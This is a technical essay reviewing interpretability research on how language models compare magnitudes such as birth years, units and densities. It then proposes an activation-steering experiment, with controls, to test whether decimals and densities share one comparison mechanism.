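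A model might also judge density by association. *OmniMatBench* lists titanium at 4.5 g/cm³ and diamond at 3.5. Diamond is famous for being hard, so a model that treated "hard" and "dense" as much the same thing would wrongly pick diamond as the denser material.

One way to test whether a model compares two values or recalls a memorized answer is to change its internal value for one of the items. A large enough change should reverse the model's answer if it compares the values and have no effect if it recalls the answer. Nobody seems to have tried this with densities, but El-Shangiti et al. did something similar with birth years.

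### Comparing remembered birth years

El-Shangiti et al. asked Llama 3 8B Instruct for people's birth and death years and the latitudes of places. They kept only the names for which it gave the right value, then wrote 5,000 questions that each compared two of them, such as "Was Cristiano born prior to Messi?" Although the model had given both values correctly when asked for each one, it often compared them wrongly. With the best of ten wordings, it got 75.6% of the birth questions, 74.8% of the death questions and 56% of the latitude questions right. With the worst wording, its accuracy on the birth questions was no better than chance.

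The researchers then used partial least squares (PLS) regression to find where the model encodes these values. Let each row of $\mathbf{X}$ be the activation vector at the last token of a name, and let $\mathbf{y}$ hold the true birth years. The first PLS component is the direction along which the activations vary most closely with the years:

$$\mathbf{v} = \arg\max_{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert = 1} \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{v},\ \mathbf{y})$$

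Further components do the same with what the earlier ones leave unexplained. With five components, PLS explained more than 80% of the variation in each of the three attributes.

To find out whether the model uses this information, El-Shangiti et al. added a multiple of the first component to the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at the last token of the second name:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

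Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Lionel Messi in 1987. If the change moves Messi's year back far enough, the answer to "Was Cristiano born prior to Messi?" should switch from yes to no. For births and deaths, the PLS direction changed clearly more of Llama's answers than a random direction did. The difference was smaller for latitude, unsurprisingly, since Llama was close to guessing on those questions. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers tested only on births, behaved much like Llama. The paper plots these effects as curves but doesn't state the share of answers that changed.

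It also counts every changed answer as a success, whichever way it changed. As in the Gemma study, a general shift towards "Yes" or "No" could be mistaken for a change in the comparison, and the random directions don't rule this out. The result is therefore good evidence that something along the birth-year direction affects the answer, but somewhat weaker evidence that the model compares two years.

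In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the intervention had the most effect near layers 3 and 12 and none from about layer 16. Hindupur and colleagues found that the same model compares whole numbers at the second number, in layers 14 and 15. If it also compares birth years in those layers, changing the second person's year should have an effect before layer 14 and none after layer 15, which is roughly what happened.

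This match is weak evidence, however, because the curve would look the same if attention heads had copied both years to the end of the prompt by layer 16 and a different comparator had ordered them there. Qwen was also poor at the task. With its best wordings, it gave the right birth year for 41% of people and the right answer to 58% of comparisons, so some of the changed answers may not have come from a comparison.

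### Known values that models don't use

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, examined the same gap between knowing and comparing using the models' answers. They asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to state values for ten attributes, including river lengths, building heights and the atomic numbers of the 118 elements. In separate prompts, they asked the models to compare pairs of items, with each pair presented in both orders. The models would have compared items substantially better if they had followed their own stated values. The smallest models did barely better than chance.

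Three cues explained many of the errors: which item came first, which was better known, and which had a name that often appears near words such as "longest". In real data these cues are often right (people write about Everest because it is high). The researchers therefore built a balanced set of questions in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the others. They then divided the model's accuracy when a cue was right by its accuracy when the cue was wrong. This ratio was almost 2 for item order in Qwen3-1.7B. It was about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for the model's own numbers rose with model size, to about 1.5 in the largest models.

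The larger models tended to rely on their numerical estimates when those were accurate or far apart, and on the cues otherwise. The 1-billion-parameter models showed almost no such difference. If density works the same way, a model might use its density estimates to compare gold with water but rely on cues to compare ice with ethanol, whose densities are close. The opening question would then be poorly suited to finding a mechanism that compares magnitudes.

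Lehmann and colleagues classed an answer as numerical reasoning when it agreed with the model's numbers and disagreed with the cues. This test would also count a memorised answer as numerical reasoning. They consider memorisation unlikely because texts seldom compare most of their pairs. That is reasonable for a thousand rivers, but less so for oil and water.

Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Their answers also agreed more often, though not always, with the numbers they stated. In some cases the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers that supported it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports a clearer improvement in GPT-4, which made mistakes about politicians' birth dates when it had to answer yes or no immediately, but could correct them when it stated the dates first. These models are older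 or fairly small, and the leading models of 2026 may rely on cues much less.

### Quantities with units

When the prompt states both densities, the model no longer has to recall them, but it may have to deal with their units. Sasaki and colleagues studied this problem for lengths and masses. Their measure of how close a comparison is combines four logarithms (to base 10):

$$QM = \log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s(u_1) - \log s(u_2)$$

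Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers, and $s(u_1)$ and $s(u_2)$ are the sizes of their units. The first quantity is larger when this margin is positive. The researchers divided 5,000 pairs into 18 bands by margin. Accuracy dropped when the margin was near zero in all seven models, and with different wordings and both short and long unit names.

A model can compare two quantities with units in two natural ways. It can combine each number with its own unit, which puts both quantities on a common scale, and then compare them. Or it can compare the numbers and the units separately, then combine the two results. Both methods give the same answer when done exactly, but they lead to different mistakes when done roughly.

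Sasaki and colleagues fitted formulas, called surrogate models, to each model's preferences, and these help show which description fits. The table gives the share of the variation that some of the surrogate models explained for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base. Close pairs have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

| What the surrogate uses | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
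| Both quantities on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| The exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| A large set of rough cues | 88.6% | 68.7% |

The exact differences predicted the model's preferences little better than full conversion did. The crude version, which ignores how much larger one number or unit is, predicted them better. Some of the contrast on close pairs comes from the test itself, because the exact margin hardly varies among those pairs and so can't explain much variation. But the crude cues also did better over all pairs, so this limitation doesn't account for their success.

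When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the difference between the numbers is $\log 110 - \log 1.2 \approx 1.96$, which favours 110 cm. The difference between the units is −2, which favours 1.2 m. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is longer. If 110 cm is replaced with 130 cm, the total becomes 0.03 and the first length is longer, but the first length still has the larger number and the second still has the larger unit. A model that used only which number and which unit is larger would choose the same side both times and get exactly one answer wrong.

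Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They searched for one subspace that carries the number difference and another that carries the unit difference, then replaced the values in each with those from a different prompt. When they did this at the last token of the second unit in Qwen3-4B-Base, the model gave the predicted answer in about 88% to 96% of cases, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50% by chance. Subspaces for the two quantities on a common scale also beat chance but did less well in every layer reported.

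These interventions support the idea that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units. The evidence that it uses crude cues comes from the surrogates, not the interventions, because the researchers calculated the interventions' predicted answers from the exact sum of the two differences. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that neither method identifies the circuit.

### Densities in g/cm³ and kg/m³

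One gram per cubic centimetre is 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, so the two units always differ by 3 on a base-10 log scale. Suppose a prompt gives the density of ice as 920 kg/m³ and that of ethanol as 0.81 g/cm³. On the log scale, ice's number is larger by about 3.06 and ethanol's unit is larger by 3, so ice is denser by about 0.06. If the prompt instead gives ice as 0.92 g/cm³ and ethanol as 810 kg/m³, ethanol has the larger number and ice has the larger unit, but ice is still denser by the same amount. A model that always chose the substance with the larger number would get only the first comparison right, while one that always chose the larger unit would get only the second right.

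When two lengths are compared, the one with the larger number often has the larger unit too, as in 5 km and 2 cm. This almost never happens when one density is in g/cm³ and the other in kg/m³, because everyday solids and liquids have values of roughly 0.5 to 20 in g/cm³ and 500 to 20,000 in kg/m³. For example, gold at 19.3 g/cm³ is denser than water at 1,000 kg/m³ but has the smaller number.

A kilogram is more than a gram and a metre is more than a centimetre, but a kilogram per cubic metre is a smaller unit of density than a gram per cubic centimetre. If a model judged the unit by the "kg", both the number and the unit would seem to favour 810 kg/m³ over 0.92 g/cm³, and the model would wrongly choose 810 kg/m³ with some confidence. If this prediction is right, mixed-unit densities could be harder to compare than the results for length and mass imply.

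When both densities are in the same unit, the unit difference is zero, so the number difference is the most promising thing for density and decimal comparisons to share. The missing experiment would test whether the number-difference subspace found with "0.92 g/cm³ or 0.81 g/cm³" also controls the answer to "9.8 or 9.11". Sasaki and colleagues gave that subspace 512 dimensions in their main tests, so an overlap alone would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

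### Attributes that run together

Overlap in how a model stores density, weight and hardness might look like a sign of a shared mechanism for magnitudes. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of overlap in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models. They trained partial least squares (PLS) probes on one attribute and tested them on others, using data on 402 people (the years they were born, died and started work) and 777 places (area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude).

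Some overlap is inevitable, because people born later also start work later. The researchers therefore used partial correlation, which removes the part of a relationship that a third variable could explain. If $\hat{Y}$ is the probe's prediction, $Y$ the attribute of interest and $Z$ the other attribute, then

$$r(\hat{Y}, Y \mid Z) = \frac{r(\hat{Y}, Y) - r(\hat{Y}, Z)\, r(Y, Z)}{\sqrt{\left(1 - r(\hat{Y}, Z)^2\right)\left(1 - r(Y, Z)^2\right)}}$$

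They call a probe faithful if it still tracks its own attribute after this correction, and contaminated if it instead tracks another attribute when the model answers a question about that attribute.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe for population mostly tracked population, with a corrected correlation above 0.7 for population and below 0.3 for area. The probe for area separated the two less well, at under 0.6 for area and over 0.4 for population. The overlap was even greater for the years people started work. A probe trained on those years predicted birth years better than the probe trained on birth years did. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models encode well-known attributes more strongly and that less familiar ones get mixed with them. Density is probably less familiar than weight, so the output of a density probe might correlate substantially with weight.

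They also found that much of this information is present even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. When the prompt was only a name, such as "Texas", probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an average correlation of 0.74 with the true values, compared with 0.82 when the prompt asked about the attribute. So a model might have some representation of ethanol's density at the word "ethanol", before the question mentions density.

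Other numbers in the prompt can shift these representations. Takagi and colleagues put worked examples before each question, so that "What is the area of Sapporo?" came after the areas of towns such as Anaheim and Gdynia. The models' answers moved towards the average of the examples, and this effect was stronger with more examples and in smaller models. The probe's reading at the final question mark followed the example average more closely than the eventual answer, especially in larger models. Larger models seem able to answer correctly even when the probed representation has shifted.

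The shift is less surprising because the examples in that prompt are also areas, and a person who knew little about Sapporo might use the other towns as a guide too. A stricter test would instead put years or prices before the question about area.

### Does overlap imply a common comparator?

Takagi and colleagues' results are relevant to whether models use a common code for magnitudes, but they don't show which components put two sizes in order, because the researchers compared no pairs of items and changed no activations directly. Population contaminated the area probe, which is what one would expect if the model used a partly common code for "the size of the number this question asks for". A fully common code should contaminate the area and population probes about equally, but the contamination was unequal. Takagi and colleagues also say that they found no single subspace for numerical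 attributes in general.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, give another reason for caution about assuming a shared mechanism. They examined how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B represent ordered values in four tasks: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of code, positions in a table, and the number of digits in a written number. For each task, they found the 20 attention heads that most rearranged the distances between values. Any two tasks shared between zero and eight of these heads, and no head was in the top 20 for all four. In Gemma-2-2B, several learned features were important for more than one task, but they mostly responded to the value zero or the start of a structure, rather than to order in general.

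None of these tasks involves a comparison, and Bassi and Tomar chose the heads by how they change the geometry rather than by how they affect answers. The results are therefore only mild evidence against a general mechanism for ordered quantities. The zero detectors give a better reason for caution about components that are active for both decimals and densities.

### Tests of weight, hardness and size

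Researchers have tested language models on physical properties for some years, but apparently not on density, though a small study could be easy to miss. *NEWTON* (2023) includes statements such as "Grater is more sharp than clothing" and counts an answer as right if it agrees with most human judges. *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?* (2023) includes 654 comparisons of mass, such as between a hair dryer and a red Lego brick, and a set of hardness comparisons based on the Mohs scale.

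The mass comparisons are too easy to reveal much about a mechanism for comparing magnitudes. The heaviest object weighs 2.664 pounds and every pair differs by more than a pound, so the heavier object always weighs at least 1.6 times as much as the lighter one. Even the smallest possible ratio is just outside the range that Sasaki and colleagues count as close. A model could do well by sorting objects into "light" and "heavy". Weight is also a poor substitute for density.

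*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) makes better use of *NEWTON* questions. It pairs a question about whether a clothes hamper or ice cream should go at the top of a backpack with a version in which a word such as "top" becomes "bottom". The objects stay the same but the right answer changes, so a preference for one of the names can't produce both right answers. "Which is denser?" and "Which is less dense?" would make a similar pair. The backpack question is less suitable because the answer depends on weight, fragility and what people normally pack.

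### Where a common comparator could enter

If a prompt gives both densities in the same unit, a mechanism for comparing written decimals could compare them as soon as the model has read the second number. If the units differ, the same mechanism could still compare the numbers, but other components would have to compare the units and combine the results. Disabling the mechanism should then reduce accuracy most on same-unit questions.

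When the prompt gives masses and volumes, the comparator could act on the quotients, if the model calculates them. But there is another possibility, because the logarithm of the ratio of two densities splits in the same way as the margin for units:

$$\log \frac{\rho_A}{\rho_B} = (\log m_A - \log m_B) - (\log V_A - \log V_B)$$

In the earlier example, A is 460 g in 500 cm³ and B is 567 g in 700 cm³. In base-10 logarithms, the mass difference is −0.09 and the volume difference is −0.15, so subtracting the second from the first gives about 0.06 in favour of A. A model could do this by using a number comparator twice, once for mass and once for volume, and subtracting the results, without representing a density. If the comparator gave only which value was larger, the model would have only the information that B is heavier and bigger, which isn't enough to determine which is denser.

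When the model has to recall the densities, a shared comparator could act at the name of the second substance only if both values are available by then in a form it can use. The birth-year results suggest that a recalled value can influence a comparison starting in the first half of the network. That would be early enough in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but a density may take longer to retrieve than a birth year.

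## Testing the hypothesis with activation steering

If a model uses the same mechanism to compare decimals and densities, some changes to its activations that alter its answers about decimals should also alter its answers about densities. To test this with activation steering, a researcher derives a vector from decimal comparisons and adds it to the model's activations while the model answers density questions, then repeats the test with a vector from density comparisons and questions about decimals. Recent research on steering helps in designing this test, largely by showing how often a vector changes answers for reasons that have little to do with the task it came from.

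### Changing a size or changing the decision

Steering can use two kinds of vector. A magnitude vector makes the model treat an item as larger. One way to compute it is to subtract the average activation at the last token of small numbers from the average for large numbers. Adding it at the last token of "ice" should raise the density the model assigns to ice. A decision vector represents the outcome of a comparison, such as "the first item is larger". Adding the vector for that outcome should make the model favour the first item, whatever it is.

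The magnitude vector tests the comparator's input, and the decision vector tests its output. A magnitude vector from decimals should work on "ice" only if the model encodes the density of ice in much the same form as a written decimal. A decision vector should transfer only if later components use the outcome in the same form in both tasks. If both vectors transfer, one comparator is the simplest explanation, but the model could still have two comparators whose inputs and outputs have the same form. A researcher has to intervene on the neurons themselves to rule that out.

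At least for whole numbers, the results of Hindupur and colleagues suggest adding the magnitude vector after layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the last token of the item it is meant to change, and the decision vector after layer 15, at the last token of the second item.

A decision vector that contains no information about size is hard to get. The usual method contrasts prompts where the first number is larger with prompts where the second is larger. On average, the first group has larger first numbers and smaller second numbers, so the vector contains those differences too. Choosing the prompts more carefully can't remove both. If the two groups had the same average first number and the same average second number, the average of first minus second would also be the same, but it has to be positive in one group and negative in the other.

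A partial remedy is to remove the vector's components along the known size directions. If a decision vector then loses most of its effect, it was mainly a magnitude vector. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same method with other directions in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, where they steered models towards using tools. In three models, their vector kept over two thirds of its effect after they removed the directions associated with refusal, sycophancy and engagement.

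### From decimals to densities, step by step

The experiment has five steps:

1. Write several hundred pairs of decimals and several hundred pairs of substances that the model orders correctly. Put each pair in both orders and keep the wording of the two tasks close, as in "Which is larger, 9.8 or 9.11?" and "Which is denser, ice or ethanol?" Keep questions that state the densities separate from those that don't.
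2. Derive a vector from half of the decimal pairs.
3. Use some of the remaining decimal pairs to choose the layer, token position and strength.
4. Add the vector to the density questions with the same settings and measure how the answers change.
5. Derive a vector from the density pairs and add it to the decimal questions.

For a decision vector, let $\mathbf{h}_i^{+}$ be the activation for pair $i$ when the larger number comes first, and $\mathbf{h}_i^{-}$ the activation when it comes second. The vector $\mathbf{d}$ and the steered activation $\mathbf{h}'$ are then

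$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{+} - \mathbf{h}_i^{-}\right), \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + c\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the steering strength, as a fraction of the length of the activation being changed. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an audit of 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, shows why this scaling matters. In Qwen3 models of different sizes, unscaled vectors made by the same method were between 12% and 27% as long as the residual stream, so the intervention was much stronger in some models than in others. Activations for decimals and substances might also differ in length.

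The natural measure of steering's effect is the change in the model's preference for the first item, defined as the log-probability of that answer minus the log-probability of the other. The researcher should score whole answers, because a model that splits numbers into single digits starts both "9.8" and "9.11" with the token "9". Accuracy is a poor measure because the same vector helps on questions where the first item is right and hurts on the others. Dong and colleagues raised a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's rate of tool use from 37% to 55%, but its accuracy fell by only 3 points.

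Too much steering damages the model. In the audit, a "Paris" vector at a strength of 0.2 made Llama-3.1-8B set a short story in Paris, but at 0.35 the model repeated "Parisian". Dong and colleagues therefore considered only strengths at which the model could still tell the two kinds of question apart about as well as before. They also show why the strength should be chosen and the effect measured on separate data. In phi-4, a small effect disappeared when they used half of the examples for each.

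The layer is harder to choose. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers often pick by hand the vector with the strongest or most interpretable effect. In this experiment, that rule could select the wrong part of the model. Every Qwen3 model in the audit did best with steering about 80% of the way through the network, the deepest of the three options in the main search. In a 28-layer model that is around layer 22, well after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares whole numbers. A vector added there could affect the answer readout in both tasks without acting on a comparator.

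It would be better to limit the search to layers with separate evidence of a comparison, such as layers 13 to 15 in this model, and to report the whole curve across layers. If a decimal vector changed decimal answers only when added before layer 16, but density answers only when added near layer 22, that would count against a common comparator, even though the vector had transferred.

### The transfer ratio

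The size of the transfer only means something in relation to what is possible. Let $E(\mathbf{v})$ be the average effect of adding vector $\mathbf{v}$ to the density questions. The transfer ratio compares the decimal vector with a vector derived from densities, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length:

$$T_{\text{decimal} \to \text{density}} = \frac{E(\mathbf{d}_{\text{decimal}}) - E(\mathbf{d}_{\text{random}})}{E(\mathbf{d}_{\text{density}}) - E(\mathbf{d}_{\text{random}})}$$

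Suppose, for example, that the decimal vector moves the preference by 0.8, the density vector by 1.5 and random vectors by 0.2. The ratio is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1.5 − 0.2) = 0.46, so the decimal vector has a little under half of the density vector's specific effect. If random vectors moved the preference by 0.7 instead, the ratio would fall to 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.13, even though the effects of the decimal and density vectors stayed the same.

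The density vector must come from pairs not used in the test, or the denominator will be too large. If the density vector barely does better than random vectors, the ratio is unstable and the test provides little evidence about transfer. This could easily happen when the model has to recall the densities. Researchers should therefore report all three effects as well as the ratio, with an estimate of their uncertainty.

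Even if the 0.46 is well measured, it is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) provides a rough one. It reused interventions that change a model's numerical answers across text and images, and they kept between 23.4% and 69.2% of their effect, with an average of 45.5%. A comparison using the same model and the same kinds of question would be more useful. Testing vectors derived from liquids on metals would show how well steering transfers within density judgement, which is about the most one could expect from vectors derived from decimals.

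The ratio may also depend on the steering strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) has the subtitle "One Gain Ratio Does Not Identify Potency and Efficacy". In pharmacology, potency is how small a dose produces a given effect, and efficacy is how large the effect can become. A decimal vector might move density answers as far as a density vector does, but only at twice the strength. The ratio would then be low for weak steering and approach 1 after the density vector's effect levelled off. Testing several strengths would reveal this.

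If a decision vector transfers from decimals to densities, it should also transfer back. *Beyond the Readout* found that transfer between text and images depended on the direction, so some difference between the two ratios wouldn't be surprising. For example, recalled densities may be noisier than written decimals, which would make the density vector less accurate. But a single comparator could not easily explain a ratio close to 1 in one direction and close to 0 in the other.

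### Separating the comparison from the answer

A vector that makes the model more likely to answer "ice" could represent that ice is larger, that the first item is larger, or that the first option is the answer. With a yes-or-no question, the vector could just make "Yes" more likely, a bias that already complicates research on decimals. To distinguish these possibilities, the table lists the answer that each vector should make more likely if the model uses it as described.

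| Question | Magnitude vector, added at "ice" | "The first item is larger" | "The first option is the answer" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is denser, ice or ethanol? | ice | ice | ice | no change |
| Which is denser, ethanol or ice? | ice | ethanol | ethanol | no change |
| Which is less dense, ice or ethanol? | ethanol | ethanol | ice | no change |
| Is ice denser than ethanol? | Yes | Yes | unclear | Yes |
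| Is ice less dense than ethanol? | No | No | unclear | Yes |
| Which is in Peru, Lima or Quito? | not applicable | no change | Lima | no change |

Changing the order of the items separates a magnitude vector from a decision vector. Asking which is less dense separates both of them from a vector that marks the answer. For the yes-or-no questions, the researcher can also calculate how much of the effect belongs to the word "Yes". Let $s_{\text{denser}}$ and $s_{\text{less}}$ be the shifts towards "Yes" when the question says "denser" and "less dense". Then

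$$\text{comparison} = \frac{s_{\text{denser}} - s_{\text{less}}}{2}, \qquad \text{preference for Yes} = \frac{s_{\text{denser}} + s_{\text{less}}}{2}$$

With hypothetical shifts of 0.9 and 0.5, the comparison accounts for only 0.2 of the first shift and the word for the other 0.7. A researcher who asked only "Is ice denser than ethanol?" would attribute all 0.9 to the comparison.

Dong and colleagues needed a correction of this kind. They asked models whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. The trained models became more willing to say that using the tool was wise. When the question was whether using it would be a mistake, most of this shift reversed, because the models had mainly become more willing to say "Yes". Something besides the word did carry over in two of the models, where the training affected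 benchmarks with no yes-or-no answers more than training on a plain preference for "Yes" did.

Labelled answers cause a similar problem. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured steering under several ways of encoding the answer. On a scale standardised against random vectors, the average effect was 4.94 with the original encoding and 5.49 when models answered directly, but about 0 when the encoding was reversed. One likely explanation is that the vectors carried both a meaning and a label, and that their effects cancelled out under the reversed encoding. A vector derived from questions with the options "A" and "B" is therefore a poor test of transfer to other questions with the same two letters. The safest design is to derive the vector from questions answered with a number and test it on questions answered with the name of a substance.

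The "less dense" control needs careful interpretation because the signal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may mark the correct answer rather than the larger number. In that case, a real decision vector would favour "ice" in both "Which is denser?" and "Which is less dense?" We would then need the Lima question to distinguish the comparator from a general preference for the first option. If a vector affects all of these questions equally, the result provides no evidence about magnitudes.

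### Random vectors and unrelated tasks

Steering with random vectors shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), where this control worked well, steered Qwen2-7B along a learned direction related to the correctness of its answers. That direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction at right angles to the learned one. This result isn't typical. When Dong and colleagues steered 16 models, 11 moved significantly in the intended direction, and only four of those also passed the random and right-angle controls.

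A completely random vector is also a fairly easy opponent. Activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and most random vectors lie almost entirely outside them. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore adds two harder controls. One uses random combinations of the eight directions along which activations vary most. The other keeps the real training pairs but randomly reverses the sign of each difference:

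$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \pm 1$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the difference between the two activations for pair $i$. In the decimal test, shuffling amounts to tossing a coin for each pair to decide which order counts as "first larger". The resulting vector reflects everything about the prompts except the consistent part of the ordering. The researcher could generate a hundred of these vectors, scale each to the length of the real one, and count how many do as well. This count is more informative than subtracting an average, because random vectors with strong but opposite effects can average to zero. One weakness is that a shuffled vector can still partly line up with the real one, and *SteerCheck* measures how much.

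Vectors from other tasks are a different kind of control. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested steering vectors across datasets and kinds of prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, the effect depended mainly on the setting in which researchers applied the vector, and hardly on the setting it came from. In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently on only one dataset, and vectors from every dataset were effective there.

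If density questions were like that dataset, a decimal vector would have a transfer ratio near 1, but so would most other vectors, so the result would not be evidence of a shared comparator. Researchers can check for this by applying vectors from several tasks to the same density questions. If the model has a general comparator, vectors from price and length comparisons should transfer well, and a vector from "Lima or Quito?" should not. If they all transfer equally well, the density questions are just easy to influence.

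### The one cross-domain attempt

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) is the nearest published test of transfer between quantities, though it involved neither decimals nor comparisons. The study found directions for properties such as birth year and elevation, changed the activations along them, and recorded the values that models then stated. The stated values mostly rose with the size of the change, with rank correlations of 0.84 for birth years and 0.88 for elevation. The study also checked whether changing one property affected others, such as whether a birth-year direction changed population, and found some side effects.

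Asking the model for the quantity itself is a good way to check a magnitude vector. If a vector derived from decimals raises the model's representation of the density of ice, the model should also give a higher figure when asked for that density, whereas a decision vector should not change the figure. Side effects between related properties, such as a change in death year when birth year is steered, would be weaker evidence of a common code.

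Yadav (2026) seems to have tried steering comparisons across domains. *LLMs Counting Digits, Not Storing a Number Line*, an unreviewed personal blog post, describes taking the magnitude direction from one kind of quantity and adding it to a model's middle layers while the model judged another kind. The project covered eight domains, including population, distance, price and weight. Steering within a domain changed the model's judgements, and steering across domains seemed to have a smaller effect, but random directions changed the judgements by a similar amount. Yadav attributed this to a general bias caused by disturbing the model, and stopped using steering as evidence.

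That was the right decision, and it also means the attempt is not evidence against the hypothesis. When random vectors do as well as the real one, the numerator of the transfer ratio is close to zero and very noisy. The post doesn't give the effect sizes, so we can't tell how large a transfer the experiment could have missed. The numbers also appeared in the prompts, so even a clear success would have provided little evidence about densities that a model has to recall.

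Yadav reports another result that suggests the transfer would be small. The directions that best predicted magnitude in different domains had an average cosine of only about 0.12 to 0.25. If a vector's effect depended only on its component along the target domain's direction, transfer ratios should be about that size. An experiment would need many questions to distinguish a ratio of 0.2 from zero. However, the ratio could be higher than the cosine implies, because the best direction for predicting a number isn't necessarily the one the model uses. The study of chain-of-thought steering also found a vector that worked on other datasets without being aligned with their vectors.

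### Does the model use the vector as a size?

A large enough vector can change a model's answer without resembling anything that normally happens in the model. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied this with two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. Each task had one prompt with correct examples and one with scrambled examples. They measured how far steering moved the model from the scrambled prompt's answer towards the right one. A score of 1 means that steering had the same effect as copying the last token's activations from the correct prompt in the chosen layer and every later one.

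Steering scored 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations for the two prompts. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that length, the scores dropped to 0.007 and 0.017. Length alone doesn't explain the result in Llama, where equally long vectors from other sources did little, but in Qwen three such vectors did slightly better than the intended one.

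Comparison may be a more promising case, because the patches of Hindupur and colleagues often changed the answer while moving the activation only as far as another real prompt would. A transfer test should express each steering strength as a multiple of a natural difference in activations, such as the change caused by swapping the two numbers. If a decimal vector affects density comparisons at one or two times that size, it may well be acting through the model's normal computation, but an effect that appears only at 26 times is much harder to interpret.

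Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They fine-tuned models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then changed the model's internal value for the current state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards a particular answer.

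Researchers could run a similar test on density. Suppose a magnitude vector raises the model's internal value for the density of ice from 0.92 to about 1.1 g/cm³. The model should now answer that ice is denser than water, at 1.00, but still less dense than the plastic PMMA, at 1.19. A vector that only makes the word "ice" a more likely answer would tend to do so in both comparisons. It could still happen to flip only the closer one, so researchers would need to compare ice with many substances of different densities to see whether the answers change at a consistent point.

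Another useful check is what happens without artificial steering. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), which examines how models choose between numbers, replaced selected activations with values recorded under different instructions or histories. On average, this moved the output only weakly towards what the other context would have produced, even though steering had strong effects in other settings. Some individual replacements had large effects that partly cancelled out. A small average transfer from decimals to densities could also hide large opposing effects, so researchers should report the results for individual pairs.

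### Neurons that respond to numbers

The audit of 17 models suggests that increasing the activity of neurons that respond to large numbers would be a poor substitute for steering with the vector. Researchers recorded neurons while the models read "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40. In every model, the best neuron's activity correlated strongly with the number (0.68 to 0.98 on numbers held back for testing). The researchers didn't steer these neurons, so the results don't show that the models use them to compare anything.

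The kind of neuron they found also depended on how they searched. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number produced only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls. A search that allowed curved responses also found neurons whose activity peaks at an intermediate number, such as one in Llama-3.1-8B that responds most to numbers near 18. Increasing that neuron's activity might make 5 seem larger and 35 seem smaller, so it would be useless as a magnitude vector even if it tracks the number closely.

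The audit did test steering on ordinary concepts. Forcing the most selective neuron for a concept to be active made the text worse without introducing the concept, whereas adding a vector spread over many neurons introduced it. To pass, the "Paris" vector had to favour words related to Paris over words related to Tokyo, the "Tokyo" vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither. With the best settings, between 71% and 100% of concepts passed in the Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. These criteria would also suit comparison. For decimals, adding a vector for "the second item is larger" should have the opposite effect to adding one for "the first item is larger".

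The outcome of steering may depend on the choice of model. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the neurons with a peak responded fairly similarly to digits and to number words, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.70. In most of the Qwen models, the correlation was below 0.55, so their neurons may respond more to particular tokens. If the neurons Qwen uses for comparison also do this, a vector derived from digits could transfer poorly to the names of substances. This would be inconvenient because researchers understand comparison best in Qwen.

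### When transfer fails

A decimal vector might have no effect on densities simply because it is a poor steering vector. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions. Steering was much more reliable for some behaviours than for others, and it can push individual answers the wrong way even when the average effect is positive. It tended to be reliable when the differences between the paired training activations pointed in similar directions.

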